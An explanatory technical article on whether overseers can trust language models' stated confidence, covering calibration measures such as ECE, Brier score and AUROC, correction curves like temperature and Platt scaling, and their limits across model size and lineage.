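# Should overseers trust a model's stated confidence differently depending on its size and lineage?

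## What does a model's stated confidence tell an overseer?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People use these models to answer questions, write code, sort documents and carry out longer tasks, and some of the output is wrong in all of these uses. An overseer, which may be a person, a team or another program, has to decide which answers to accept, check or refuse.

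An overseer can easily ask a model for both an answer and the probability that it is right, and the reply will look something like "Canberra, 95%". That probability is the model's stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence in the research literature. The model generates it in the same way as the answer, and nothing guarantees that answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time. They may be right that often for one model and only 60% of the time for another. If such differences vary predictably with a model's size or lineage, an overseer can use those facts to correct for them; otherwise, somebody has to measure each model separately.

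### Where a confidence figure can come from

While writing, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these over the tokens of an answer gives the probability of that exact string:

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(w_1 \mid q) \times P(w_2 \mid q, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_T \mid q, w_1, \dots, w_{T-1})$$

Here q is the prompt, and w_1 to w_T are the answer's T tokens. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take its T-th root. Token probability measures how likely the model is to write a particular string, which is not quite the same as how likely the answer is to be true, because a model that could phrase a correct reply in ten ways spreads its probability over all ten. Overseers can also use token probabilities only if the provider returns them, and some providers no longer seem to. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread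 on OpenAI's developer forum, one user quoted the error to expect from GPT-5 models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's forum, a user reported that those two models returned no token probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

An overseer without these numbers can ask the same question several times and use the share of replies that match the most common answer as the score. This method needs only the model's text, but each extra reply takes as much compute as the first. Reasoning models need a lot of compute per reply because they write out long intermediate steps before answering. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 60,000 tokens per reply.

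An overseer can get a model's stated confidence from a single text reply, so the method works for both open and closed models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) could therefore use it to test 15 leading models. Text is also all that users and downstream programs see in deployment, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out.

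A model's stated confidence appears to be largely separate from its internal information about its own accuracy. According to *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), models carry well-calibrated information about their accuracy along one direction in their internal activations, while stated confidence lies along another, almost at right angles to it. Stated confidence also depends on how it is requested. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for wrong answers. If the formats measured the same thing, they would rank the questions in much the same order, but the rank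 correlations between them were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the numeric scale, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher, and in 27% of those cases the model chose to pass when given the option. The largest of these models has only 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

### Two models that both give 90%

Suppose an overseer asks each of two models 200 questions with known answers, and both state 90% confidence in every answer. Model A gets 176 right and Model B gets 124. If the overseer skips review for any answer with stated confidence above 80%, 24 errors from Model A and 76 from Model B go unreviewed. The overseer cannot tell the two models apart by their stated confidence.

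A model is calibrated if a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are right. Model A is close to calibrated, since 88% of its answers at a stated 90% are right, but Model B is not, since only 62% of its answers at that confidence are right. The simplest summary is the calibration gap, mean stated confidence minus accuracy, which is +0.02 for Model A and +0.28 for Model B. A positive gap means overconfidence.

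An overall gap can hide errors that cancel, as when a model is overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others. Expected calibration error (ECE) guards against this by sorting answers with similar confidence into bins and averaging the size of the gap in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of answers, B_m is the set of answers in bin m, acc is the share of those answers that are right, and conf is their mean confidence. Model A's answers all fall in one bin, as do model B's, so each model's ECE equals the size of the gap between its accuracy and its mean confidence, which is 0.02 for A and 0.28 for B.

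The Brier score dispenses with bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. Model A scores (176 × 0.01 + 24 × 0.81) / 200 = 0.106, and Model B scores 0.314. Lower is better, and the expected score is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. For that reason, ffrench-Constant and colleagues chose this score. Several of their 15 models scored worse than a baseline of calibrated guessing, despite reasonable accuracy.

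Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and calibration does not measure it. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance level is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Models A and B both score 0.5 because every answer carries the same 90% confidence. If the overseer reads each of Model B's 90s as 62, Model B becomes perfectly calibrated on these answers. Its ECE drops to zero and its Brier score to 0.236, but its AUROC stays at 0.5. All 200 answers then go to review, which stops the 76 errors, but the confidence scores don't help reviewers find them.

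Model C also gets 124 answers right, but it states 95% confidence on half of its answers and 85% on the other half. It gets 90 right in the first half and 34 in the second. Its gap and its ECE are both 0.28, the same as Model B's, but its AUROC is 0.80. Once the overseer learns that answers given at 95% are right 90% of the time and those given at 85% are right 34% of the time, the rule passes the first half, which contains 10 errors, and holds back the second, which contains 66.

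The Brier score responds to both properties, and a formula from weather forecasting, the Murphy decomposition, separates them:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the mean squared gap across bins, so lower is better. Resolution is how widely the bins' accuracies spread around overall accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty is accuracy times (1 − accuracy), which does not depend on the confidence figures. For Model B the sum is 0.078 − 0 + 0.236 = 0.314, and for Model C it is 0.131 − 0.078 + 0.236 = 0.289.

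With real models, ECE alone can favour the less useful signal. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement among ten replies. But agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Once corrected, stated confidence stayed near the models' average accuracy, much like the forecasts of someone who always predicts the historical mean. AUROC can also mislead. In a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026), a score that reflected only how hard each question was, and ignored the answer, reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

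In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) review earlier work on factual questions and report that confidence signals usually distinguish right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that had an AUROC of 0.71 and got 25% of its answers wrong. Cutting the errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant discarding 52% of the right ones. Even at an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was about 28%.

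Del and colleagues measured three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. A single stated confidence gave an average AUROC of 0.71 in mathematics, 0.74 in other science and technical subjects and 0.69 in the humanities. Agreement between two replies did worse in all three areas, while agreement among eight did better. Averaging stated confidence with agreement over two replies beat either signal alone, even with eight replies. Stated confidence is therefore informative, but an overseer who can sample a second reply should probably do so and combine the two signals.

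### How far to trust the measurements

With 200 answers at a true rate of 90%, chance alone moves the observed rate by about two percentage points. Model A's gap of 0.02 could therefore be due to chance, but Model B's is far too large for that.

ECE is harder to interpret because it adds up absolute differences, so random misses in different bins cannot cancel. If 200 answers, all with confidence near 90%, are divided evenly among 15 bins, each bin holds about 13. Even under perfect calibration, the share of right answers in a bin differs from 90% by about seven points on average, and the ECE comes out near 0.07 instead of zero. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated this sample size with an image classifier's confidence pattern and found the same upward bias, which was worst for perfectly calibrated models. ECE can also come out too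 low when errors within a broad bin cancel. Bins that hold equal numbers of answers reduce the bias, as do estimators that subtract the expected noise.

A low overall ECE can also hide poor calibration in a subgroup. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a multilingual model had an ECE of 0.045 across all Portuguese requests but 0.312 on those about dates and times. Small-sample bias explains part of that difference, but hardly all of it.

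### Stated confidence against token probability

A model trained only to predict text tends to have token probabilities that match its accuracy fairly well. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that human raters prefer and can spoil that match. This is partly why interest in stated confidence grew. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether simply asking a model for a probability would match its accuracy better than its token probabilities did. It used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat, with questions from TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science exams) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

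Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE). Much of the gain depended on the prompt. On SciQ, GPT-4's own probabilities had an ECE of 0.219. Asking for one guess and its probability gave 0.201, while asking for four guesses, each with a probability, gave 0.056. Claude 1 did worse on SciQ when asked for a single guess (0.265 against 0.216), and Llama-2 improved inconsistently. Because many of these models were closed, Tian and colleagues estimated the baseline probabilities from ten sampled replies instead of using token probabilities directly.

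Kim and Kang (2026), in *Asking Is Not Enough*, read actual token probabilities from open models and found that whether stated confidence was better calibrated depended on the prompt used to obtain those probabilities. The May 2026 version of the paper covers three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four question sets. With the bare question as the prompt, which was the default, stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) only 0.029 lower on average, and had the lower ECE in just 7 of the 12 combinations. With the longer prompt that requests a guess and a probability, token probability had an ECE 0.060 lower. With roughly 1,000 questions per combination, changing the ECE formula made almost no difference.

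A later revision, with five models and 20 combinations, is less favourable to stated confidence, which had a mean ECE of 0.43, against about 0.31 for token probability under either prompt. Token probability had a similar ECE under both prompts even though the same answers averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the longer prompt, while accuracy was about one half on three of the four question sets. Which measure discriminated better also depended on the prompt. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, while token probability had 0.57 under one prompt and 0.76 under the other.

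Given these results, we can no longer assume that the stated confidence of a model trained on human feedback is generally more reliable than its token probabilities. The results don't overturn the 2023 figures, which came from different models and prompts and used a sampled baseline.

In another experiment in the May version, Kim and Kang inserted ready-made answers into the prompt and asked only for the probability that each was correct. Correct answers received 0.83 on average, plausible wrong ones 0.78, and answers that belonged to a different question 0.24. The stated probability depended strongly on whether an answer fitted the question and only weakly on whether it was true, which matters to anyone who uses one model to rate another's answers. For answers the models had produced themselves, the averages were 0.91 when right and 0.81 when wrong, both above the 80% line in the example.

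### Size, family, lineage and the possible corrections

An overseer can rarely look up a model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. An overseer therefore usually has to measure calibration or infer it from what is known about the model.

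Size means the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. For closed models, an overseer may know only a product tier. A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, in several sizes and generations. Lineage is broader and covers a model's developer, base model, stages of training, and any model it was distilled or fine-tuned from. A model's family name may therefore not reflect its whole lineage. DeepSeek-R1-8B, one of the models Del and colleagues tested, is an 8-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning generated by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. A rule based on family would have to classify it as either DeepSeek or Qwen.

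A correction curve converts stated confidence into an estimated probability that the answer is right. It is fitted on answers already marked right or wrong. The candidate policies differ in which answers share a curve.

| Policy | What shares a curve | When the corrected number is right |
|---|---|---|
| One correction for all | Every model | All models misstate confidence alike |
| One per size class | Models of similar size | Size settles the error, whoever the developer is |
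| One per family | One developer's line | Family settles the error, whatever the size |
| One per model-task pair | One exact version on one kind of task with one prompt | The labelled sample is large enough and nothing has changed since |
| None | Nothing | The raw number is already right, or no decision rests on it |

Pooling Models A and B gives 300 right answers out of 400, so a single correction would lower both models' stated confidence from 90% to 75%. That is 13 points too low for Model A and 13 too high for Model B. Grouping by size or family helps only if the two models fall into different groups and each resembles the rest of its group. Fitting a separate curve for each model on each kind of task gives 88% for Model A and 62% for Model B. But ten models on twenty kinds of task need 200 curves, which takes 40,000 marked answers at 200 per curve.

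## How is stated confidence corrected, and what can no correction repair?

To fit a correction curve, the overseer needs nothing from the model except its replies. The overseer asks it questions with known answers, using the same model version and prompt that will be used in practice, and marks each reply right or wrong. The overseer then fits the curve to some of the marked replies and tests it on the rest, because a flexible curve can match the data it was fitted to almost perfectly and still do badly on new answers.

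Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, did this for eleven open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge (grade-school science) and TruthfulQA, giving a letter and its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. For each of the 22 model-task pairs, Shen fitted the curves on 200 questions and tested them on the rest, 1,271 for ARC and 617 for TruthfulQA.

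Bad labels can spoil a curve before fitting starts. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always picked the first letter would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, that strategy scored 24.8%. The overseer also needs a rule for replies without a readable number. Llama3.2-1B gave a usable confidence only 71.6% of the time, and Shen's procedure sends unreadable replies to a person. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, counted refusals and empty replies as wrong. Either rule can work if the overseer applies it both when fitting the curve and when using it. Answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so they all belong on the same side of the split between fitting and test data.

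The test can also show that the raw number was better. Qwen2.5-14B had an ECE of 0.023 on ARC before correction, and the three methods Shen tried raised it to between 0.028 and 0.033. The difference is small enough to be noise, but it gives no reason to adopt a curve. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal rule for this decision that works like a series of bets on the test questions. The overseer starts with a stake of 1, which grows whenever the corrected number has a smaller squared error than the raw one and shrinks whenever the error is larger. With a single candidate curve, the overseer adopts it only if the final stake is at least 20. A curve that does not lower the expected error has at most a 5% chance of passing.

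### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both work on log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Log-odds are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Temperature scaling divides them by a constant T and converts the result back to a probability:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

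A stated confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, so its log-odds are ln 9, or 2.197. Dividing this by a temperature of 2 gives 1.099, which is odds of 3 to 1 and a probability of 0.75. A temperature of 10 gives a probability of 0.55, and a temperature of 100 gives 0.505. The result never falls below 0.50, however high the temperature. Temperatures below 1 raise the stated confidence instead, which suits an underconfident model.

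Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a slope a and adds a shift b:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \operatorname{logit}(c) + b\bigr)$$

Suppose answers given at 0.90 are right only 40% of the time. The log-odds of 0.90 are 2.197 and those of 0.40 are −0.405, so with a slope of 1 the shift must be about −2.60. The same correction lowers a stated 0.95 to 0.58 and a stated 0.80 to 0.23. With a slope of 1/T and no shift, Platt scaling reduces to temperature scaling.

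The slope matters when a model's stated confidences are too close together. Model C in the earlier example was right 90% of the time when it stated 95% and 34% of the time when it stated 85%. A Platt curve with a slope of 2.36 and a shift of −4.76 passes through both points. The best single temperature, about 3.05, changes the stated 95% to 72% and the stated 85% to 64%. It pulls both numbers towards 50%, but the true rates are much further apart than the stated ones.

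A program finds the constants by trying values to minimize some measure of error on the fitting data. The usual measure is log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the curve gave to the actual outcome. Shen instead picked the temperature with the lowest ECE.

### Where temperature scaling fails

Shen proved that temperature scaling cannot calibrate a model that always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time. The proof takes a few lines. A confidence above 0.5 has positive log-odds. Dividing a positive number by a positive temperature leaves it positive, so every corrected confidence is still above 0.5, and so is their mean. ECE is never smaller than the gap between that mean and accuracy, because opposite errors cannot cancel in it. Whatever the temperature, therefore:

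$$\text{ECE} > 0.5 - \text{accuracy}$$

Gemma3-1B got 25.5% of the ARC questions right, so temperature scaling could not bring its ECE below 0.245. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. In eight of the 22 pairs, the fitted temperature reached 100, the highest value Shen allowed. Five of the eight ended with an ECE within one percentage point of the lowest that temperature scaling could reach, and the other three ended between 1.5 and 3 points above it. All eight involve models of 3 billion parameters or fewer, which stated high confidence although their accuracy was at or not far above chance. Rewording the prompt made no difference to the one such model that Shen retested.

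The choice of method matters much less away from this limit. In Shen's results table, temperature scaling has the lower ECE in six pairs, by at most 0.019, although the text describes Platt scaling as better throughout. Platt scaling's largest advantage is 0.23. An overseer who knows that a model gets most answers right could use either method, but Platt scaling is the safer default, since it requires only one more constant.

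Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, compared the same methods on two 3-billion-parameter models. The model first answered a question and then, in a second step, rated its confidence from 0 to 99. PopQA and NQOpen ask for facts in free form, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test over 57 subjects. The researchers fitted each curve on half of the answers and tested it on the other half, with these results for ECE:

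| Model and questions | Raw | Platt | Temperature | Histogram | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.008 | 0.302 | 0.147 | 0.075 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.016 | 0.304 | 0.033 | 0.054 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.191 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.232 | 0.078 |

The temperature scaling results fit Shen's proof well. Qwen2.5-3B answered about 20% of the NQOpen questions correctly. If it almost always stated more than 50% confidence, the lowest ECE that temperature scaling could reach was near 0.30, and the measured ECE was 0.304. On MMLU, where Llama-3.2-3B is right more often than not, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE of all the methods.

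A very high fitted temperature is a warning sign even for a larger model. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted a temperature of 47.9 to a 7-billion-parameter model on medical exam questions. That compresses the model's stated confidence, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.0, into a range of 0.50 to 0.62, so a stated 0.99 becomes 0.52. An overseer can then learn little more from the corrected number than that the model is right about half the time.

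### Curves without a fixed shape

Histogram binning assumes much less about the error in stated confidence than temperature and Platt scaling, which assume that it follows a simple formula. The overseer sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and replaces each stated confidence with the share of right answers in its bin. If answers given with 90% to 100% confidence are right 71% of the time, the corrected confidence for all of them is 71%.

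Isotonic regression uses the data to group stated confidences into bins and gives each bin one corrected value, so that a higher stated confidence never gets a lower corrected one. Suppose a model gives equal numbers of answers at 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% confidence, and they are right 50%, 60%, 55% and 80% of the time, respectively. Accuracy drops between the 85% and 90% groups, so the method merges them and corrects both to 57.5%.

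Beta calibration uses a more flexible formula than Platt scaling. It gives one weight to the logarithm of the confidence and another to the logarithm of one minus the confidence, then adds a shift, so the curve can bend differently near 0 and near 1. When the two weights are equal in size and opposite in sign, it is the same as Platt scaling.

| Method | What the overseer fits | Stated 0.90, right 40% of the time | Effect on the order of answers |
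|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One constant | Stays above 0.50 | None |
| Platt scaling | Slope and shift | Can reach 0.40 | None if the slope is positive |
| Beta calibration | Two weights and a shift | Can reach 0.40 | None if the curve rises throughout |
| Histogram binning | One rate per bin | Can reach 0.40 | Merges values and can reverse them |
| Isotonic regression | A rising staircase | Can reach 0.40 | Merges values |

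No correction method is best in every case. Isotonic regression had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in twelve of Shen's 22 pairs, a higher one in seven and the same in three. *Pinocchio* reports an ECE of 0.009 for isotonic regression and 0.034 for Platt scaling on pooled answers from seven recent models. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) also found that isotonic regression often reduced ECE most, but it studied mathematics questions and corrected token probabilities rather than stated confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) studied confidence expressed in words and found Platt scaling consistently better than temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning.

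The usual objection to flexible methods is that they overfit. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, decided against histogram binning and isotonic regression for this reason, because test sets in software engineering are small. Stated confidence may be less prone to overfitting than token probability, because if a model uses only twenty different numbers, isotonic regression can fit at most twenty steps. That would explain why isotonic regression still worked in Shen's tests with 200 labels.

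Overfitting is also unlikely to explain the weak isotonic and histogram results in *Wired for Overconfidence*. Half of MMLU is about 7,000 labeled questions, enough that both methods should have come close to Platt scaling, yet histogram binning made the ECE worse than no correction. The cause may be a problem with the split or the implementation, so the table is better evidence about the limit of temperature scaling than about which flexible method to use.

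### Round numbers

Most correction methods were developed for image classifiers and similar programs, whose confidence can take almost any value, but language models state round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to give their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on general-knowledge, arithmetic and common-misconception questions. Each model used between 15 and 28 different numbers, and its three most common made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 stated 95 on 42.1% of questions and was right on 85% of those.

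A correction curve can lower Gemini's stated confidence of 100 to 79%, which is a real improvement. But the stated confidence is 100 for more than two thirds of the answers, and the curve gives all of them the same 79%. The overseer can accept all of those answers or review all of them, but can't use the confidence to decide which ones to review.

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B label short film reviews as positive or negative. It used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its replies gave 95%. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. Because the model used so few values, an overseer who needed 98% accuracy would have to move to the next available threshold, which set aside 39.7%.

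Clustering also makes the fit less certain. Model B in the earlier example stated 90% every time and was right 62% of the time. A slope of 1 with a shift of −1.71 and a slope of 0 with a shift of 0.49 both fit those answers perfectly. If Model B later states 70%, the first curve will correct it to 30% and the second to 62%. An overseer cannot tell from the fitting data which is better, and should therefore check how many labelled answers lie near a stated confidence before relying on its correction.

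A stated 100% causes a separate problem because its log-odds are infinite at any temperature, so the overseer has to enter a slightly lower value. With a temperature of 2, a 100% entered as 0.99 becomes 0.91, while one entered as 0.999 becomes 0.97. The choice of value would determine the corrected figure for most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by using a scale that stops at 99.

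Two changes to how overseers collect stated confidence reduce the clustering. Dai and Wang tried several scales and found that, for every model tested, confidence tracked correctness better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. On their measure, where 1 means that confidence uses all the information behind the answers, Llama-4-Maverick's score rose from 0.82 to 0.89 and GPT-5.2's from 0.92 to 0.95. Merdjanovska and colleagues read the probability of every possible digit and averaged over them, so a model that splits its probability between 85 and 95 gets a value in between. Across four data sets, this raised the number of distinct values from at most 12 to at least 630. On the film reviews, the overseer could then reach 98% accuracy by setting aside 28.1% of the answers. However, AUROC barely changed, from 0.661 to 0.670. The method also works only where the provider returns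 token probabilities.

### Applying softmax twice

Standard software for temperature scaling can also distort stated probabilities. It expects raw scores, which can be any number, and converts them into probabilities with a function called softmax: raise e to the power of each score, then divide by the total. A stated probability has already been through that kind of conversion, in the sense that the options add up to 1. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, worked out what happens when someone feeds stated probabilities into softmax as if they were raw scores. With K options, each result must lie between these bounds:

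$$\frac{1}{K-1+e} \;\le\; q \;\le\; \frac{e}{K-1+e}$$

With two options, even complete certainty comes out as 0.73. With 60 options, as in one data set of voice commands, it comes out as 0.044. The fitted temperature then has to undo this flattening, so it no longer shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. On film reviews, the original probabilities were overconfident, which calls for a temperature above 1, but the software returned 0.31, which normally indicates underconfidence.

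The remedy is to take logarithms first. Luo and colleagues apply it to a single stated number s by treating it as a choice between "right", with probability s, and "wrong", with probability 1 − s. Taking logarithms, dividing by T and then applying softmax gives

$$\frac{s^{1/T}}{s^{1/T} + (1-s)^{1/T}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(s)}{T}\right)$$

which is the temperature formula from before. At a temperature of 1 it leaves 0.90 at 0.90, as it should. Without the logarithms, 0.90 would turn into 0.69 before any fitting had begun. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2023 and early 2024, so their calibration results are out of date, but the arithmetic holds for any model.

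### Why a curve cannot improve the ranking

Suppose one strictly increasing curve g corrects all of a model's answers. For any two answers i and j, g(c_i) is greater than g(c_j) exactly when c_i is greater than c_j, and the two are equal exactly when the stated numbers are equal. AUROC depends only on such comparisons. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) writes it as a sum over all pairs of one right answer i and one wrong answer j:

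$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{right}}\, n_{\text{wrong}}} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{right}} \; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wrong}} \Bigl( \mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j] \Bigr)$$

Replacing each c by g(c) leaves every term unchanged, so AUROC stays the same. The answers with corrected confidence of at least 0.8 are exactly those with stated confidence of at least the value that g maps to 0.8. An overseer who sets a threshold on corrected confidence therefore accepts the same answers, including the same errors, as with the matching threshold on stated confidence. The curve is useful for estimating the error rate at each threshold, but it doesn't help the overseer find the wrong answers.

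This limit is severe for the models Shen tested. AUROC ranged from 0.468 for Llama3.2-3B on TruthfulQA to 0.655 for Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, where 0.5 is chance. The few values below 0.5 are close enough to it to be noise. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly, and Platt scaling brought its ECE to 0.051, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its corrected confidence is accurate on average but almost useless for choosing which answers to check.

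Hayes and colleagues found the same pattern in much stronger models. They pooled 1,953 answers that seven such models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, gave to questions hard enough to produce many mistakes. Platt scaling cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.299 to 0.034 but left AUROC unchanged at 0.610.

Isotonic regression raised it to 0.644, which the proof allows because a step function is not strictly increasing. When answers at 90% are right less often than answers at 85%, the stated order is wrong more often than it is right, and merging the two groups turns those comparisons into ties worth half a point each. But merging also leaves fewer thresholds to choose from. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3. In the worst cases only one level remained, so the overseer could only accept everything or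 accept nothing. Every fitted Platt curve kept all the levels. An overseer who needs a choice of thresholds therefore has good reason to prefer Platt scaling, even where isotonic regression has a slightly lower ECE.

The proof covers one curve applied to one set of answers. Fitting a separate curve to each set can change how answers from different sets rank against each other. Models A and B from the earlier example both state 90% every time, so their pooled answers have an AUROC of 0.50. After separate corrections, A's answers get 88% and B's get 62%, and the pooled AUROC rises to 0.67. The overseer now knows to check B's answers first, but the confidence figures still don't help rank answers within each model. Lin and colleagues apply the same idea within a single model by grouping similar pieces of code and fitting a Platt curve for each group. This worked better than one curve for all,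 though they corrected token probabilities rather than stated confidence. In both cases the improvement comes from information outside the confidence figure, either which model wrote the answer or what kind of code it was.

Dey and colleagues put this into a formula. The expected squared error of a corrected number has three parts:

$$\text{squared error} = \underbrace{N}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{hidden information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat{c} - q(c))^2\bigr]}_{\text{mapping error}}$$

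Here q(c) is the true share of right answers at stated confidence c. Noise is error that nobody could predict from the question and the answer, and hidden information is error that somebody could predict from them but not from the stated confidence. A correction curve changes only the mapping error, which comes from the gap between c and q(c). In one example, a model states 0.90 for every answer and is right 80% of the time, and all its mistakes come from confusing minutes with hours. Correcting 0.90 to 0.80 lowers the squared error from 0.17 to 0.16 and the ECE to zero. The remaining 0.16 is all hidden information, because anyone who checked which questions involve converting between minutes and hours could predict every mistake.

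*Pinocchio* is an attempt to recover such information. Hayes and colleagues trained a separate 8-billion-parameter model to read a question and an answer and estimate whether the answer is right. On the same 1,953 answers, it had an AUROC of 0.863 when given labels naming the benchmark and the model that wrote the answer, and 0.813 without them. Its probabilities had an ECE of 0.107, which is worse than that of Platt-corrected stated confidence, so an overseer who used it would still want to fit a correction curve to its output.

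### Changing the model instead

A critic could fairly object that correction curves adjust stated confidence without fixing the cause of the error. If models hold better information about their own accuracy than they state, developers should get them to state it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* locates that information inside three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and describes a two-stage attempt to use it. In the first stage, a simple linear formula uses the model's internal activations to predict how often the model will solve the question. In the second, the model rates its confidence without solving the question, while a program adds a fixed pattern to its activations. Adding more of the pattern raises the stated number, so the program picks the amount that should make that number match the prediction.

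On competition mathematics, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. Unlike a single curve, this method can change the ranking, because its adjustment differs from question to question. But it requires 50 confidence statements per question, separate from the run that produces the answer, and labelled questions to train the linear formula. The researchers compared the averaged confidence with the success rate over 50 attempts instead of with one right or wrong answer, so their ECE figures are not comparable with Shen's. They did not report results for an ordinary Platt curve.

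Zhao and colleagues did make that comparison, with a simpler intervention. They found ten components in each model that raise stated confidence, and weakened their effect by the same amount on every question. With the best setting, ECE fell to 0.020, 0.103, 0.088 and 0.074 for the four combinations, in the order of the table above. Platt scaling had a lower ECE on all four. The comparison is not quite even, because they tested the intervention on all the answers and the curves on half. They present the intervention as evidence about where overconfidence arises, and do not claim that it beats a fitted curve.

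Retraining can also improve how well a model's stated confidence ranks its answers. Luo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward that depends on this ranking. On questions like those in training, the most confident tenth of its answers were right 66.0% of the time, against 45.5% after training that rewarded only correctness. On other question sets the figures were 62.0% and 52.6%. A third version, trained to be calibrated, had the lowest ECE on the main question set, 0.03 against 0.20 for the version trained on ranking, but it ranked its answers less well. A developer who has to choose would do better to train for ranking, because a curve can repair calibration afterwards but cannot repair ranking. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) reports that fine-tuning also improved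 calibration, with little or no loss of accuracy, though mainly for confidence computed from token probabilities.

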